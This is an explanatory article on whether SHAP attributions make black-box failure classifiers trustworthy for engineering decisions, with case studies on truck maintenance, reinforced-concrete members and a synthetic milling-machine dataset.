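# Do SHAP explanations make black-box failure classifiers trustworthy for engineering decisions?

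## Failure classifiers and SHAP values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its input variables. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a group's winnings among its players. Engineers now apply SHAP to failure classifiers, which are models that assign a component, machine or task to a failure category, or simply predict whether it will fail. Many of these are black-box models, which means that how they reach a prediction is too complex for a person to follow. SHAP explains their predictions post hoc, meaning after the model has been trained and without changing it. Researchers disagree about how far engineers can rely on such explanations when deciding whether to stop a production line or redesign a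 part.

### From readings to a decision

A failure classifier receives one row of numbers for each case. Each number is the value of one input, or feature, such as a column's width or a gearbox's temperature. The classifier returns a probability for every category, and software usually reports the most likely category as the prediction. Many classifiers compute in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.05 has log-odds of about −2.9.

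*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) uses data from 33,641 Scania trucks to classify the wear of one engine component, which the dataset does not identify. The data include 107 operational inputs and eight facts about each truck's specification. The output is one of five classes, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail).

The dataset's cost table assigns 500 units to calling a truck healthy when its component is about to fail, and 10 to putting a healthy truck in the most urgent class. If those were the only two possible mistakes, an alarm would lower the expected cost whenever the probability of failure exceeded 10/510, or about 2%. The selected model therefore raised alarms freely. Among 5,045 test trucks, it put 51 of the 60 that were about to fail in the most urgent class, along with 2,928 of the 4,903 healthy ones. Its total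 cost was 37,733, compared with 49,671 for flagging every truck. However, Dimidov and colleagues concede that this many false alarms turns predictive maintenance back into a kind of preventive maintenance, the routine checking it was meant to replace.

A planner who only has to choose whether to stop a machine needs the predicted probability of failure to be about right. A structural engineer strengthening a column that will probably fail in shear, or a process engineer adjusting a setting on the line, needs to know which input to change and what the change would do. The prediction does not contain this information, so explanations look most attractive for these decisions.

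The truck classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, a common choice for data in tables. A single decision tree is easy to read because each prediction follows a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the vibration is above some level. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier trees, and combines them all (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*). The result is accurate but too large for anyone to read. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model of this kind to predict mortality. It had 6,765 trees of up to four levels each, so one prediction could involve 27,060 tests, too many for a list of them to be a useful explanation.

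### Why engineers ask for explanations

Technicians and reliability engineers learn to reason from physical mechanisms. Coulibaly and Hamlich (2026), in *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance*, regard their reluctance to follow an opaque model as legitimate caution, because such a model can go wrong without any outward sign. With an explanation, they can compare the model's reasoning with known mechanics. Suppose a classifier predicts shear failure for a short column with little transverse steel. It is reassuring if the explanation attributes the prediction to the height and the steel, but if it attributes the prediction to the laboratory that tested the column, the model has probably learned a quirk of the dataset.

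Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, point out that a team cannot easily see whether an opaque model depends on a sensor fault or a spurious correlation. The best demonstration that SHAP can help comes from a hospital. Lundberg and colleagues took a model that predicts how long a medical procedure will last, simulated its deployment on later data, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but when they used SHAP to divide the error, instead of the prediction, among the inputs, the plot for room 6 shifted visibly where the mislabelling began. The same technique exposed a real, previously unnoticed fault, a temporary configuration problem in the medical records that affected the input for general anaesthesia. A miswired thermocouple on a factory line is a similar problem,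 but the factory would have to learn the true outcomes before it could compute the error, and for rare breakdowns that may take a long time.

Shutting down a production line is expensive, and Hamilton and Ali note that regulators, safety rules and contracts may all require a traceable reason for a decision. A failure probability of 0.5, without an explanation, gives a plant manager little justification for losing a shift's output.

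### The Shapley formula

SHAP measures everything from a baseline, the model's average prediction over a reference dataset. An attribution is the share of a prediction that an explanation method assigns to one input. To find it, imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time and recording how far the prediction moves when input *i* arrives. The size of the move depends on which inputs are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order of arrival:

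$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is a set of inputs revealed before input *i*. *v(S)* is the model's expected prediction when only the values of the inputs in *S* are known. The square bracket is the change in that expected prediction when the value of *i* is also revealed. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, because there are |*S*|! ways to arrange the inputs before *i*, (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and |*F*|! orders in total. The fractions add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted average of these changes, and φ, the SHAP value, is in the same units as the prediction.

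The case for this particular average is a uniqueness proof. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out the four axioms behind it:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the result with every input and the result with none.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every group get the same value.
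- Null player: an input that never changes the result gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, the values add too. For a model that sums many trees, this means the values for the whole are the sums of the values for each tree.

Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes a property they call consistency. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and colleagues found that an earlier heuristic for explaining trees lacked this property, so changing a model to make an input clearly more important could lower that input's attribution.

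The proof shows that there is only one set of values for a given *v*, but *v* depends on how the analyst treats an input as unknown. There is more than one defensible way to do this, so two analysts can both apply the method correctly and get different numbers.

Efficiency gives SHAP its best-known property, additivity. The baseline plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i$$

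where φ₀ is the baseline. Nothing is left over. It is worth being clear that this holds for every prediction, including the wrong ones. Each of the 2,928 false alarms in the truck data has a set of SHAP values that adds up perfectly.

### A bearing with two sensors

Suppose a classifier uses two inputs, vibration and temperature, to predict the probability that a particular bearing will fail. With neither reading, the model's average prediction is 0.05, which is the baseline. The prediction is 0.20 with vibration alone, 0.10 with temperature alone, and 0.50 with both. The inputs can be added in only two orders, vibration first or temperature first.

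| Order of arrival | Change from vibration | Change from temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.275 | 0.175 |

The two values sum to 0.45, and 0.05 + 0.45 gives back the prediction of 0.50.

However, the averaging hides the joint effect of vibration and temperature. Alone, vibration adds 0.15 and temperature adds 0.05, for a total of 0.20. The remaining 0.25, more than half of the rise in predicted risk, appears only when both readings are present. The formula splits it equally between them, so neither SHAP value shows that it comes from the combination. Hamilton and Ali list this among SHAP's limitations, noting that additive contributions can oversimplify complex dependencies. Lundberg and colleagues offer a partial remedy in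 SHAP interaction values, which give pairs of inputs their own share.

### Computing and reading the values

With two inputs, the sum takes a minute to compute, but with the 107 operational inputs of the truck data, each input could join any of 2¹⁰⁶ groups, about 8 × 10³¹. TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, uses the branching structure of trees to compute exact values in a practical time without enumerating the groups. KernelSHAP works for any model. It runs the model on many combinations of known and unknown inputs and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. LIME, a rival explanation method, takes a similar approach.

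A waterfall plot shows one prediction. The chart in SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide starts at the baseline, and each bar moves the total up (red) or down (blue) until it reaches the prediction. For the bearing, red bars of 0.275 and 0.175 would carry the total from 0.05 to 0.50. When there are several classes, each input has a separate SHAP value for every class, so a truck has five sets of values and a waterfall plot can show only one.

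SHAP values for different classifiers can be in different units. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default output is in log-odds for a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular boosting package, and in probabilities for random forests from the scikit-learn package. How much a log-odds SHAP value changes the risk depends on the starting probability. A value of 1 raises a probability of 0.05 to about 0.13 and a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. Someone who reads a log-odds chart as percentage points will misjudge the risk, sometimes badly.

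The usual summary of a whole model ranks the inputs by their mean absolute SHAP value over all cases. This ranking is compact, but it omits the sign of each effect and doesn't distinguish rare large effects from common small ones. Suppose a crack detector adds 0.40 to the predicted risk of one machine in a hundred and nothing to the others. Its average is 0.004, so it ranks below an input that shifts every machine's risk by 0.01. For this reason Lundberg and colleagues prefer beeswarm plots, which draw a dot for each case, positioned horizontally by its SHAP value and coloured by whether the input was high or low.

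Rankings also often appear without error bars. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the average behind these rankings is widely used, but that no method existed for computing a confidence interval for its value under the process that generated the data. They derive one. Without such intervals, readers may be unable to tell whether the inputs ranked third and fifth really differ.

### Three questions about an explanation

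An engineer can ask three questions about the bearing's two SHAP values. Are they faithful to the model, meaning that they correctly describe how it reached 0.50? Are they true of the physical system, so that an intervention (a deliberate change to one variable) would change the failure? Does seeing them lead to a better decision? These questions are central to the engineering cases that follow, from concrete columns to the inspection of electronic products.

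For the bearing, the first answer is yes. The four probabilities are the model's own and the arithmetic is exact.

Suppose a crack in the bearing's raceway, the track the balls run on, is causing the vibration and will also destroy the bearing. The model has learned from past records that strong vibration precedes failure, which is correct and useful. A maintenance crew that reads 0.275 as the benefit of reducing vibration might fit a damper to the housing. The vibration reading and the predicted probability of failure would both drop, but the crack would keep growing. Lowering the temperature, which has a smaller SHAP value, could help more if heat is thinning the lubricant and speeding up the wear. The SHAP values would then be faithful to the model but rank the two interventions in the wrong order.

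SHAP's own developers give this warning. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, uses simulated data on subscription renewals, so every true effect was known in advance. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and running into bugs reduced it, but customers who needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often. SHAP also gave advertising a good deal of credit, although it had no effect, because it summarized two inputs that did.

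The SHAP values correctly reflected the causal effect of one input, the state of the regional economy. That input was independent of the other inputs and of unmeasured factors, which Dillon and colleagues give as the condition for a predictive model to answer causal questions. I doubt many sensors on a single machine meet this condition, since load, speed, vibration and temperature tend to rise and fall together.

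The truck classifier may be a real example of the problem. Its highest-ranked input was the time step of the truck's last reading, and medium-to-low values pushed the prediction strongly towards "about to fail". Because wear accumulates, one would expect late readings to do this instead. The cause could be how the data were collected. If a truck's record stops at the repair while healthy trucks stay in the study, short records will be associated with failure without causing it. Defects that appear early in a component's life would produce the same pattern. SHAP cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and engineers cannot check the other leading inputs against the mechanics because they have names like 397_31 and 459_19.

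A yes to the second question does not settle the third. Suppose overheating really is ruining the bearing and the temperature's SHAP value reflects that. If the costs are like those for the trucks, the planner should stop the machine at any failure probability above 2%, and the baseline of 0.05 is already higher than that. The explanation doesn't change the decision to stop, although it may help the repair crew later. An explanation can also do harm, because a convincing one may persuade the engineer to accept a wrong prediction later. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means people follow the model when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

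An attribution can also improve a decision without revealing anything about the state of the bearing. Suppose the technician sees 0.275 for vibration, checks the accelerometer, and finds it hanging loose from its mount. By prompting that check, the attribution has prevented a needless stoppage.

Only a study of people making decisions can answer the third question, and such studies are less common than SHAP plots. Coulibaly and Hamlich write that the effect of fast methods such as TreeSHAP on operators' confidence still needs to be tested empirically. Confidence is also a poor measure of good decisions, since an operator who fully trusted the truck classifier would send 2,928 healthy vehicles to the workshop.

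## Concrete columns, walls and joints: ranking the inputs behind a predicted failure mode

Reinforced-concrete (RC) members that resist sideways earthquake forces can fail in two main ways. In flexural failure, a member bends until the steel bars along its length yield, or stretch permanently. Yielding steel still carries load and absorbs energy, so the member cracks and deforms visibly before it gives way. In shear failure, the member loses strength abruptly, with hardly any deformation beforehand. Modern design codes therefore aim for flexural failure rather than shear failure.

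The failure mode depends on whether a member reaches its bending strength or its shear strength first. Deger and Kaya (2021), in *Glass-box model representation of seismic failure mode prediction for conventional RC*, explain that a member fails in shear when the sideways force needed to make its longitudinal bars yield is greater than its shear strength. Short members are vulnerable because a force acting over a short height causes little bending, so it takes a large force to yield the bars. Transverse steel, the hoops or stirrups around the longitudinal bars, adds shear strength. Adding longitudinal bars raises the bending strength, so a column that would have failed in bending may fail in shear instead.

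Engineers assessing an older building need to know a member's likely failure mode before they choose how to strengthen it. The American standard ASCE 41 classifies walls by aspect ratio, the height divided by the length. Walls below 1.5 are treated as shear-controlled, walls above 3 as flexure-controlled, and the rest as mixed. When Deger and Kaya applied this rule to 176 tested walls, it matched the observed mode in only 52% of them. The standard is deliberately biased towards brittle failure for safety, but a classifier still has plenty of room to do better.

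### Columns and shear walls

Researchers in this field usually collect published laboratory tests, train a classifier on most of them, measure its accuracy on the rest, rank the inputs by mean absolute SHAP value, and compare the ranking with mechanics. Mangalathu, Hwang and Jeon (2020), in *Failure mode and effects analysis of RC members*, did this for columns and shear walls, the stiff walls that carry sideways loads. Their random forests, in which many decision trees vote, correctly classified 84% of the columns and 86% of the walls held back for testing. They found that geometry and the reinforcement indices (the proportion of steel multiplied by its yield strength and divided by the strength of the concrete) were critical. They also concluded that engineers cannot properly identify failure modes from geometry alone.

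Tahmassebi, Motamedi and colleagues (2021), in *An Explainable Prediction Framework for Engineering Problems*, trained XGBoost models on the same database of 311 circular and octagonal columns. Each column has four inputs: the aspect ratio, the axial load ratio (the vertical load relative to the concrete's capacity), and indices for the longitudinal and transverse steel. The model classified 91% of 94 test columns correctly, whereas always predicting flexure would score 70%. It recognised 65 of the 66 flexural failures and 12 of the 13 shear failures, but only 9 of the 15 mixed flexure-shear failures. On 393 walls, with nine inputs and four failure modes, accuracy was 87%.

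The gain over Mangalathu and colleagues on columns is about seven specimens out of 94, and a different random split could change that. Tahmassebi and colleagues did repeat the split 1,000 times, and the split they had reported was in the upper tail of the results on a measure of how well the model separates the classes.

The aspect ratio ranked first in their SHAP rankings for both columns and walls. For columns, its mean absolute SHAP value was 1.5 times that of the transverse steel and 3.8 times that of each of the other two inputs. A higher aspect ratio and more transverse steel moved the prediction towards flexure, while more longitudinal steel moved it towards shear. For walls, the next-ranked inputs were the indices for the steel in the boundary elements, which are the reinforced ends of the wall.

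Tahmassebi and colleagues also compared the SHAP ranking for columns, computed on the test data, with XGBoost's own importance scores from the training data. The two rankings matched, and they took this as a sign that the model was not badly overfitted (fitted to accidents of the training data). But an overfitted model could produce the same match, so the evidence against overfitting is the test accuracy.

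More broadly, they hoped that understandable rankings would do a lot to foster trust in such models. They did not ask any engineers to use the rankings, so the study doesn't show whether that trust would be appropriate.

### Design equations from SHAP values

Karampinis, Karabini and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Equations for the Prediction of the Failure Mode of Reinforced Concrete*, went further and used SHAP values to build equations an engineer could calculate by hand. They studied beam-column joints, where a beam meets a column. The better failure mode is for the beam's steel to yield before the joint fails in shear, because part of the structure may collapse if the joint fails first.

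Their data came from 486 laboratory tests in 153 earlier studies. They removed eight tests with extremely strong concrete, which left 478, of which 53% had the worse failure mode. They reduced 13 original variables to seven inputs, partly by multiplying each amount of steel by its yield strength, and trained an XGBoost model of at most ten trees. Its accuracy was about 84% in ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the model on nine tenths of the data, scores it on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has been used for scoring.

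The beam's reinforcement and the concrete's strength ranked highest in the SHAP analysis, with 22.9% and 22.3% of the total importance. The ratio of beam height to column height was also fairly important, and the axial load mattered little.

The equations rely on SHAP values being additive. If a simple curve approximates each input's SHAP value, the sum of the curves and the baseline approximates the model's log-odds of joint shear. Karampinis and colleagues plotted each input's SHAP values against the input, tried several types of curve, and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy. The result has separate logarithmic terms for the beam's steel and the column's steel, a linear term for the height ratio, and terms for concrete strength and stirrups. If the total is zero or more, the engineer predicts joint shear.

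The coefficient on the logarithm of the beam's reinforcement is 1.321, so doubling that reinforcement adds 1.321 × ln 2, or about 0.92, to the log-odds of shear failure. For a joint with a 50% probability of shear failure, this would raise the probability to about 71%.

The equations were about 78% accurate, compared with about 84% for the XGBoost model, so they misclassified over a third more joints. Some of the loss probably comes from interactions between inputs. The effect of concrete strength depends on the rest of the joint, so two joints with equally strong concrete can have different SHAP values for it, but a single curve gives both the same value. Karampinis and colleagues considered adding interaction terms but decided that the extra complexity was not worthwhile. The equations also leave out the axial load and whether the joint is interior or exterior.

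At the usual threshold of 50%, the equations identify about 80% of the joint-shear failures. Lowering the threshold to 37% raises this to 95%, while overall accuracy falls only to about 75%. The lower threshold is probably better for a safety check because, as with the truck classifier, a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

SHAP may not have been necessary. An analyst could fit a logistic regression with the same five terms directly to the 478 outcomes, without training XGBoost first. Karampinis and colleagues argue that their method makes it easier to choose each term's shape, but they don't report how a direct fit would have performed.

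### Does agreement with mechanics validate the model?

None of the three studies has a known correct ranking to compare with, so the usual check is whether the results make engineering sense. Karampinis and colleagues report that their curves are in "qualitative agreement" with the literature. Stronger concrete and more stirrups lower the predicted chance of joint shear, and a stronger or deeper beam raises it. The columns in Tahmassebi and colleagues' study also behave as theory predicts.

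This check can catch gross errors, such as a model that relies on which laboratory ran the test. But it provides strong evidence only if some results would have counted against the model, and in this literature a surprising result can be presented as a discovery. Mangalathu and colleagues present the insufficiency of geometry as a finding about existing practice. In *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls Using Explainable Boosting Machine*, Deger, Kaya and Wallace (2023) cite consistency with experiments in support of their model and also describe nonlinear patterns in it as a source of new insight.

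Either reading may be correct in a given case. But suppose that 95% of sound models and 80% of models that had learned some quirk of the data would produce an acceptable ranking. An engineer who began with even odds that a model was sound would be only 54% confident after seeing an acceptable ranking. The pass rate for flawed models could well be high, because the aspect ratio is so strongly related to the failure mode that almost any accurate classifier will rank it near the top, whatever else it has learned. Mechanics is also vague about the rest of the order. It predicts that stirrups help, but not whether they should rank second or fourth.

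A better test would be to write down the expected direction and rough size of each effect before training, along with the results that would lead to rejecting the model.

Models that perform equally well can also disagree about which inputs matter. Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond development*, trained models on 164 wall tests to predict drift capacity, which is how far a wall can sway before it fails. Two random forests with different sets of four inputs performed almost identically on the test data, explaining 51% and 52% of the variance. SHAP ranked the wall's slenderness first in both, but the other important inputs differed. Researchers could have published either model with a plausible explanation of why its inputs mattered.

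They also found that two models disagreed about the direction of one input's effect. The input was the ratio of transverse steel at the wall's ends to the amount the design code requires. Raising this ratio increased the predicted drift capacity in a support vector machine, another kind of black-box model, but reduced it in a random forest when the ratio was already large. At most one of these effects can be right about walls, though SHAP may have described both models correctly. These models were much weaker than the failure classifiers, so such disagreements may be rarer among classifiers with 85 or 90% accuracy. I would still want to compare rankings from several models before relying on one.

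### How correlated inputs share credit

Rankings vary partly because inputs are correlated. Deger and Kaya's wall data include both the aspect ratio and the shear span ratio, which is the bending moment divided by the product of the shear force and the wall's length. The two ratios are equal for a wall loaded only at the top, so a model can use either ratio or a mixture of them and make identical predictions for such walls.

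Suppose a model uses only the aspect ratio, which raises one wall's predicted probability of shear failure by 0.40. The SHAP values then depend on how the analyst treats an input as unknown. One option is to replace it with values from other walls, ignoring the correlation between the aspect ratio and the shear span ratio. The aspect ratio then gets 0.40 and the shear span ratio gets zero. This accurately describes what the model uses, but a model retrained on a slightly different sample might use the shear span ratio instead, which would then get all the credit. This method also requires running the model on impossible walls, whose two ratios contradict each other.

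The other option is to fill in the missing inputs only with values that fit the known ones. Knowing the shear span ratio then gives the aspect ratio, so each input gets a SHAP value of 0.20, even though the model doesn't use one of them.

Inputs can also be correlated in a less obvious way, through their definitions. In the column data, the axial load ratio and the longitudinal steel index both have the concrete's compressive strength in the denominator, and the transverse index has its tensile strength there. If the concrete is weaker, all three go up together. Concrete strength therefore has no entry of its own in the column ranking, and its influence is spread across these three inputs. In the joint study, where concrete strength is a separate input, it ranks near the top. Some of the difference between these rankings may come from how the researchers defined the inputs rather than how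 columns and joints behave.

Cickovic and Serafino measured the problem in an experiment published on the Bank of England's staff blog in 2026 (*Explainability in machine learning*). They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both datasets the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance. They trained four types of model, applied SHAP and three other explanation methods, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

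With independent inputs, the estimated rankings of the top ten inputs almost matched the true rankings. With correlated inputs, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no importance moved up.

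This experiment tests whether a ranking matches the process that generated the data. It does not separate errors in the explanation from errors in the model, which may have relied on the wrong one of two correlated inputs. Both errors are equally bad for an engineer who wants to know what drives failure. The concrete studies also have a few hundred tests instead of 50,000 rows, so their models have much less information to separate related inputs.

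Some materials researchers now interpret correlated inputs in groups instead of one at a time. Ghorayeb, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance*, analysed 476 cement samples from 23 producers. Their inputs included several measures of how finely the cement was ground, and chemical phases calculated from the same oxide measurements. They reported the total SHAP value for each group of related inputs. They also write that SHAP contributions describe the fitted model and "are not interpreted as causal effects" on the cement's performance. Karamov and Karamov (2026), in *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*, predict the hardness of steel from small dents, using 21 inputs that largely come from the same measurement curve. They also interpret SHAP values by group and say that these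 values are not evidence of a physical mechanism.

Grouping inputs makes a ranking more stable but a less specific guide to action. A high total for "transverse steel" helps an engineer choose where to look, but one for "everything that depends on concrete strength" doesn't identify anything to change.

### From test specimens to buildings

Laboratory tests have an advantage over records from machines in service because the researcher sets a column's height, concrete and hoops, whereas a temperature reading is usually only observed. If the researcher varied one input and held the others constant, the difference in failure is a causal effect. Pooling tests from many programmes loses much of this advantage, since one laboratory may have tested short columns with weak concrete and another tall columns with strong concrete. *Exploring failure mechanisms in reinforced concrete slab-column joints*,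 which studies a related member, adds counterfactual and causal analysis to SHAP.

Pooling also affects the accuracy figures. Deger and Kaya's 176 walls came from 19 experimental studies, or about nine walls per study. A random split will usually put walls from one study in both the training and the test data, so the score partly measures accuracy on near-copies of the training walls. Esteghamati and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with 3,512 computer simulations of steel channels. Under ordinary cross-validation, a tuned random forest had a typical error of 5,591, compared with 20,830 for a linear model. When they held out whole combinations of the two most important dimensions, the random forest's error rose almost sevenfold to 37,320, while the linear model's rose to 26,674.

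Transfer is sometimes better than this. Ghorayeb and colleagues excluded entire producers from training and found errors of the same order as before. But in Karamov and Karamov's study, the two tree ensembles were the most accurate models on the steels used for training and the least accurate on a new one. Holding out entire studies would show whether the concrete classifiers transfer well or poorly.

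The specimens also differ from the building stock. The database's columns are circular or octagonal, whereas many buildings have rectangular ones. Its walls have symmetric sections and continuous bars, without the lap splices (overlapping bar ends) that are common in real construction. Deger and Kaya, by contrast, excluded walls with high-strength materials, openings or repairs so that their specimens would resemble existing buildings. Even so, an engineer inspecting a 1960s building may not know how many stirrups are in a joint or how strong the steel is.

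The baseline has the same limitation. In Karampinis and colleagues' model, the average predicted probability of joint shear is 53.9%, which reflects the joints that researchers chose to build and break, not the proportion of joints in any city that would fail this way. A SHAP value measured from that baseline shows how a joint differs from an average test specimen.

Changing a highly ranked input isn't necessarily a good way to strengthen a structure. Concrete strength ranks near the top for joints, but engineers can't change it once a joint is cast. The beam's reinforcement ranks slightly higher, but adding more would make joint shear more likely.

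### Models that engineers can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. Deger and colleagues adopt her position. They argue that an explanation built into a model describes what the model computes more accurately than one from a separate method.

A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and Deger and Kaya's wall data partly support it. Using all 11 inputs, a random forest classified 89.8% of walls correctly and a single decision tree only 73.7%. Deger and Kaya then tried many combinations of four inputs, and the best tree they list reached 85%. They rejected trees that contradicted mechanics, even when these were more accurate. Their final tree can be followed by hand. For instance, it gives a wall with an aspect ratio below 1.5,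 a boundary confinement ratio below 0.8 and concrete weaker than 37 MPa a 95% probability of being shear-controlled.

They report 88% accuracy for this final tree, but they measured it on the entire database, including the walls they had used to develop the tree. That figure can't be compared with the random forest's 89.8%, which was measured on walls not used to train the forest. Even the 85% is a little too high, because it is the best of many attempts on the same data.

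The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more flexible readable model. It learns a separate curve for each input, and sometimes a few terms for pairs of inputs. An engineer can read each contribution off a graph and add them up to get the exact prediction. This approach resembles the equations of Karampinis and colleagues, except that the curves are the model itself and not an approximation of another one.

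Deger and colleagues trained an EBM on 286 shear walls to predict deformation capacity, the displacement a wall reaches before failing, so the results may not carry over to failure modes. Over ten random splits, the EBM explained 83% of the variance on average, the same as a random forest and slightly more than two boosted ensembles. Its relative error was the worst of the four, at 0.41 compared with 0.28 for the random forest, although Deger and colleagues say it matches or beats the black-box models on all their measures. Their headline figure of 92% of variance explained is for a single version with four inputs, which they selected for its high score.

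| Prediction | Black-box model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure mode (Karampinis and colleagues) | XGBoost: 84% correct | Equations fitted to SHAP values: 78% |
| Wall failure mode (Deger and Kaya) | Random forest: 89.8% correct | Single tree: 73.7% with 11 inputs, 85% with the best four |
| Wall deformation capacity (Deger and colleagues) | Random forest: 83% of variance, relative error 0.28 | EBM: 83% of variance, relative error 0.41 |

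The loss in accuracy therefore ranges from almost nothing to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure. Correlated inputs are still a problem for a readable model, because an EBM can also divide an effect arbitrarily between the curves for two correlated inputs. Another way to build mechanics into a model is to use monotonic constraints, which force a prediction to move in only one direction as an input increases.

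The EBM does give engineers a chance to find mistakes before anyone uses the model. Its curve for wall thickness has unexpected jumps, which Deger and colleagues attribute to the 64 specimens exactly 100 mm thick and the 44 exactly 200 mm thick. An engineer who sees a jump at a standard laboratory size can smooth it out, which directly changes the predictions.

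## Milling machines: SHAP values where the failure rules are known

The concrete studies could only compare a SHAP ranking with what mechanics suggests. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020) allows an exact comparison. It has 10,000 synthetic rows about a milling machine, which shapes metal with a rotating cutter. S. Matzka, who introduced the dataset, generated the readings at random and used written rules to decide which operations failed, so the reason for each failure is recorded.

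Each row has six inputs: part quality grade (low, medium or high), air temperature, process temperature, rotational speed, torque, and tool wear in minutes. The air temperature varies around 300 K with a standard deviation of 2 K. The process temperature is the air temperature plus 10 K, with a further random variation of 1 K. An operation fails if it meets any of five rules.

| Failure type | Rule | Cases |
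|---|---|---|
| Heat dissipation | The two temperatures differ by less than 8.6 K and the speed is below 1,380 rpm | 115 |
| Overstrain | Tool wear × torque exceeds 11,000 min·Nm for a low-quality part (12,000 for medium, 13,000 for high) | 98 |
| Power | Torque × speed is below 3,500 W or above 9,000 W | 95 |
| Tool wear | The tool reaches a random limit between 200 and 240 minutes and, by chance, fails before its replacement | 51 |
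| Random | A 0.1% chance in every operation | 5 |

The counts add up to 364, and one operation can meet several rules, so at most 3.6% of the operations failed. A model that never predicted failure would be over 96% accurate. No model could predict every failure, because some depend on chance.

Only the heat rule uses the air and process temperatures, and it depends on the gap between them. At a given air temperature, a hotter process widens the gap and makes failure less likely. A correct explanation should therefore show risk rising with air temperature and falling with process temperature.

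The rules also stand in for the physical system, so testing an intervention only requires changing a number and reapplying them. Suppose a low-quality part running at 1,350 rpm and 60 Nm, with a gap of 8 K and 100 minutes of tool wear, fails because of poor heat dissipation. At 1,400 rpm it would not fail. At 1,450 rpm it would fail for a different reason, because the power would reach about 9,100 W. A positive SHAP value for speed would correctly link the speed to the original failure, but an engineer could not learn from it that adding 50 rpm prevents failure while adding 100 rpm causes a different one.

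### A SHAP study of the milling data

*Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight kinds of model trained on this dataset. Gradient boosting did best, explaining 77.4% of the variance with a typical error of 0.947. Linear regression explained 76.1%, slightly more than XGBoost, and a single decision tree did worst, at 56.6%.

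Zhao and colleagues then applied SHAP to the gradient boosting model. Process temperature was the most influential input, followed by torque and speed, and tool wear also mattered. Higher process temperatures consistently raised the prediction. The researchers write that this fits engineering intuition, because excessive heat is often a sign of stress or inadequate cooling.

Some of this agrees with the rules. Torque, speed and tool wear each appear in two of them. The effects of torque and speed on the prediction were mixed, as they should be when power can be either too low or too high. But process temperature appears in only one rule, and it works in the opposite direction there. Their interpretation would be reasonable for many real machines but is wrong for this one, and a reader without the written rules would probably have accepted it.

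The scores suggest that the models were not predicting a 0/1 label. This would explain the wrong direction more simply than an accident in the data, such as narrow gaps coinciding with a hot spell. A mean squared error of 0.896 with 77.4% of variance explained implies a target variance of 0.896/(1 − 0.774), or about 4.0, but a 0/1 label cannot have a variance above 0.25. The decision tree's largest error was 4.0, which is also impossible for such a label because the tree's predictions would lie between 0 and 1.

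The air temperature has a standard deviation of 2 K, so its variance is 4 K². Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the two temperatures, and 0.88² is 0.774, almost the same as the share of variance their best model explained. It looks as if they trained the models to predict air temperature instead of failure. That would also explain the ranking, because process temperature is by far the best predictor of air temperature. If so, the SHAP values may describe the model accurately but have almost nothing to do with why milling operations fail.

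A second problem is leakage, meaning that the model receives part of the answer as an input. The dataset has a column for each of the five failure types, which is 1 if that type's rule applied and 0 otherwise. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists these columns as targets, but Zhao and colleagues included at least the heat-dissipation column among the inputs, where it had a strong positive SHAP value. Every operation with a 1 in that column failed by definition, and on a real machine nobody would know the value until after the failure.

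The SHAP plot made the leak easy to see. An analyst who sees a failure type with a large SHAP value should remove that column and retrain the model. Zhao and colleagues instead took the large value as evidence that thermal management is critical, and wrote that an example combining high process temperature, high torque and a heat-dissipation failure "aligns well with domain knowledge".

### Two necessary conditions with unequal credit

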